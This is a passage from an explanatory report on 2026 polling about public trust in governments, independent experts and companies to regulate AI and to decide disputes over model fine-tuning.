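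People can also want rules without trusting the government to make good ones. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 US adults, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Americans' trust in their own government to regulate AI responsibly at 31%, the lowest of any country surveyed, compared with a global average of 54%. In British polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound. Support was this high even though 84% in the same research feared a form of capture, in which the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

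Support for independent experts is hard to turn into an institution because the polls don't cover who would appoint the experts, who would pay them or whether they could overrule a company. A private verifier that developers choose and pay might be legally independent but not what respondents had in mind.

The public's stated trust in a decision-maker is also poor evidence of how well it would perform. Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to judge whether Anthropic's disputed model was safe. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, but 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Respondents had no record of when either side had wrongly refused a request or approved a dangerous one. Their answers help predict whether people would accept a decision-maker (legitimacy in the sociological sense), but not whether it would judge fine-tuning requests well.

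Confidence in the government may also depend on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. But according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans would give the government the final say in a dispute. A fine-tuning authority whose members served fixed terms and couldn't be replaced at will by a new president might keep more of that shared support than one run by the White House.
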